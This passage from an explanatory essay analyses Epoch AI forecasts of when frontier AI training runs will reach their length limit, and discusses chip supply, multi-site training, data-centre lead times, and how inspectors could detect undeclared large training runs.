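Epoch AI's 2025 update extends the 1.4x trend and projects that leading runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. A limit 10 percent longer would postpone that date by about three and a half months. Limits of 6 to 14 months, the range implied by the more plausible rates of software progress, would put it between April 2026 and October 2028.

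A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, uses a cap of one year and projects that training runs will reach it in March 2029. The training compute of 42 leading models grew 4.8x a year, while the compute that models would have used if their hardware had run for exactly a year grew 3.2x a year. Only 19 models had the data needed for the second trend. The projected date is when the two trend lines meet, because actual runs would then last a year.

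The two dates are 22 months apart. The longer cap accounts for about half of that gap, because run length grows 1.4x a year and so takes almost exactly a year to go from 8.6 months to 12.

The rest of the difference comes from how the two analyses estimate run length. The first fits run lengths directly, and its trend implies that a leading run in early 2025 lasted about 120 days. The second infers length from the gap between two lines fitted to different sets of models, which implies only about 70 days at that date, growing 1.5x a year. The second trend takes longer to reach any cap because it starts from a shorter length, even though it grows slightly faster. Grok 3, the largest run in Epoch AI's table, took 90 days, which is between the two estimates.

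Both forecasts also assume that runs lengthen steadily and then abruptly stop getting longer. If developers become reluctant to lengthen runs well before the limit, compute growth will slow earlier and more gradually.

### Replacing time with chips

To keep compute growing 5x a year with runs of a fixed length, developers would have to increase the computing power behind their largest runs 5x a year instead of 3.6x. The supply of hardware has grown more slowly than either. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x a year from 2019 to 2025, with more chips and faster chips contributing about equally. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown about 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months.

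Developers can still train on a larger share of the chips that already exist. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 40 percent utilization, the whole site could perform about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days, roughly nine times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A developer with that much hardware could train a much larger model without lengthening its runs if it took the chips away from other work.

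Leading companies are also acquiring computing power faster than the rest of the world. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, or growth of about 4x a year. If OpenAI kept the length of its largest run and the share of its chips used for it constant, the compute for that run could also grow about 4x a year. While such growth lasts, a limit on run length would hold back OpenAI's training compute less than the general forecast implies.

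AI companies can't quadruple their computing power every year indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a 20 percent share quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the total. Keeping up 4x growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

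### Training across several sites

Finding enough electricity in one place is another obstacle to larger clusters. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors, and suggest that companies may have to spread runs across several locations. Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, as OpenAI did GPT-4.5. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of data centres designed to work together on a single training job.

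Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a plan for a 10-gigawatt training run. The plan places data centres near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States and connects them with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre. The data centres would hold about 3.7 million of Nvidia's GB200-generation chips in total, enough to perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30 percent utilization.

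At each training step, every site processes part of the batch, and the sites then combine their results before starting the next step. Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, which means 1.8 million steps of about 4.8 seconds each. Combining the results takes about a quarter of a second, mostly to transmit the data, since a signal needs only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network. Even if the chips sat idle during that time, the run would take only five more days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres.

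The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches of that size, the run would need about 32 million steps, and each step could take only 0.27 seconds if the run had to finish in 100 days. Combining the results would then take nearly as long as the training itself.

Spreading the same training over 8.6 months would lower the power it needs to about 3.8 gigawatts. The limit on run length therefore matters for electricity as well as chips, because developers that can't extend a run further need more power to make it larger.

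Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because long-distance links add engineering work and more ways for a run to fail. Building in many places also means dealing with different permit rules. Splitting a run across several sites doesn't increase the world's supply of chips.

### Building takes years

Developers can't respond quickly once runs stop lengthening. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to deploying the model, at different levels of investment:

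| What the project requires | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

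The best guess in one analysis was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Longer lead times also delay every later round of spending, because investors want to see what one round earns before they pay for a much larger one. On this reasoning, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

The estimate is rough. The same essay later gives the increase as eight months for each tenfold step, or possibly only four. Some projects are also far quicker than usual, such as xAI's first Colossus data centre, which was built in 122 days when one to two years was more typical. Among the sites Epoch AI tracks, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranges from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI estimates the dates from satellite images, permits and company statements, so these figures are also approximate.

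Epoch AI currently estimates that a gigawatt site takes 2.1 years to build. A developer would have had to break ground around April 2025 to have one ready by May 2027 and replace the growth it had been getting from longer runs. But construction time limits how fast a company's total stock of chips can grow, not how much of that stock goes to training. In 2025, Epoch AI thought leading developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share.

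### Whether the slowdown has begun

Published lengths for the largest training runs rose until GPT-4 and then levelled off, rather than growing steadily by 1.4x a year. In Epoch AI's table, the runs that set new records for compute lengthened from 15 days for GPT-3 in 2020 to 32 for Megatron-Turing NLG, 64 for PaLM and 95 for GPT-4 in March 2023. The next two record-setters, Gemini Ultra and Grok 3, took about as long as GPT-4, or about a third of the 8.6-month limit.

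Training compute grew almost as fast after runs stopped getting longer. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, it rose 4.5x a year, with run length growing 1.9x a year and computing power only 2.3x. Between GPT-4 and Grok 3, it rose 4.3x a year, with length falling slightly and computing power growing 4.4x a year. This is the best evidence that developers can use more chips instead of longer runs, although it depends heavily on Grok 3, which used seven times as much compute as any earlier model in the table.

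If leading runs had kept lengthening 1.4x a year, one in December 2026 would last nearly seven and a half months. No developer has reported a leading run close to that length, so the forecast that runs will reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027 looks doubtful, at least for pretraining. If leading runs were still about 90 days long and began lengthening 1.4x a year now, they would take a little over three years to reach the limit.

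The 2026 data on compute don't show clearly whether growth has slowed. In November, Epoch AI's dashboard still put growth at 5x a year, but this is an average since 2020, which a year of slower growth would change only slightly. In September 2026, however, the largest known run was still Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, 14 months after its release. If the record had kept growing 5x a year, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then, more than six times Grok 4's total.

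Secrecy alone may explain the missing growth, since Epoch AI has limited data on closed models released after early 2025. Growth may also have actually paused. A 2025 article in Transformer attributed the lack of very large pretraining runs to the time needed to build data centres and to the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Neither explanation involves a limit on run length.

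Chip supply is a more likely cause of any slowdown in the next few years. The amount of new computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly 6x in 2023 but has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### What inspectors can do with a limit

Governments that want to enforce rules on large training runs need to know how many chips a run would use and how long they have to find it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme in which chips save snapshots of the model in their memory at random times. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the training runs the owner has declared.

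The number of chips a run needs is its training compute divided by the compute one chip can perform in the time available. Suppose a secret run uses 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s at 40 percent utilization, in a country with one million of these chips. Inspectors examine 24 randomly chosen chips every 30 days, starting 30 days after the run begins, and any chip used in the run carries a snapshot that reveals the run. A 90-day run needs about 32,000 chips, or 3.2 percent of the total, so each inspection misses the run with probability (1 − 0.032)²⁴, or 46 percent. With two inspections before the run ends, the chance of detecting it is 79 percent.

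| Run length | Chips needed | Chance of detection before the run ends | Chance by the first inspection at or after the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 96,000 | 0% | 91% |
| 90 days | 32,000 | 79% | 90% |
| 8.6 months | 11,000 | 88% | 91% |
| 1 year | 7,900 | 90% | 92% |

The overall chance of detecting a training run is almost the same for every length, because a longer run uses fewer chips but goes through more inspections. Shavit found that making a run 100 times longer lowers the chance by less than 5 percent. But inspectors who find a 30-day run only after it ends cannot stop it, and its owner may already have copied the model. Examining six chips a week instead of 24 a month would take about the same effort and give inspectors a chance to find the run sooner, if the chips save snapshots often enough.

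Real inspections would be harder. Snapshots from before a run crosses the legal threshold cannot prove a violation, so Shavit's guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the threshold. Inspectors can compensate by aiming at a lower threshold. Shavit also assumes that the offender uses its chips at full speed, which is safer than assuming 40 percent. The 8.6-month run would then need only 4,400 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about two and a half times as many chips as under the 40 percent assumption to have the same chance of finding it.

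A limit on length is more useful for deciding which chips to monitor and how far back to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Without a time limit, even a small site would eventually fail this test. At 40 percent utilization, 2,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in four years. If inspectors can assume that nobody would train for so long, they need to count only chip-hours from the most recent months. They must still add these up across sites, because an offender could split a run among many small data centres.

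That assumption is risky because an offender that can't get more chips without attracting attention has less reason to wait for better ones. Even an offender that can would lose only about a quarter of its effective compute per dollar by training for twice the optimal length. Inspectors could allow for this by planning for runs of about 17 months, which would need 5,500 H100s at 40 percent utilization or 2,200 at full utilization.
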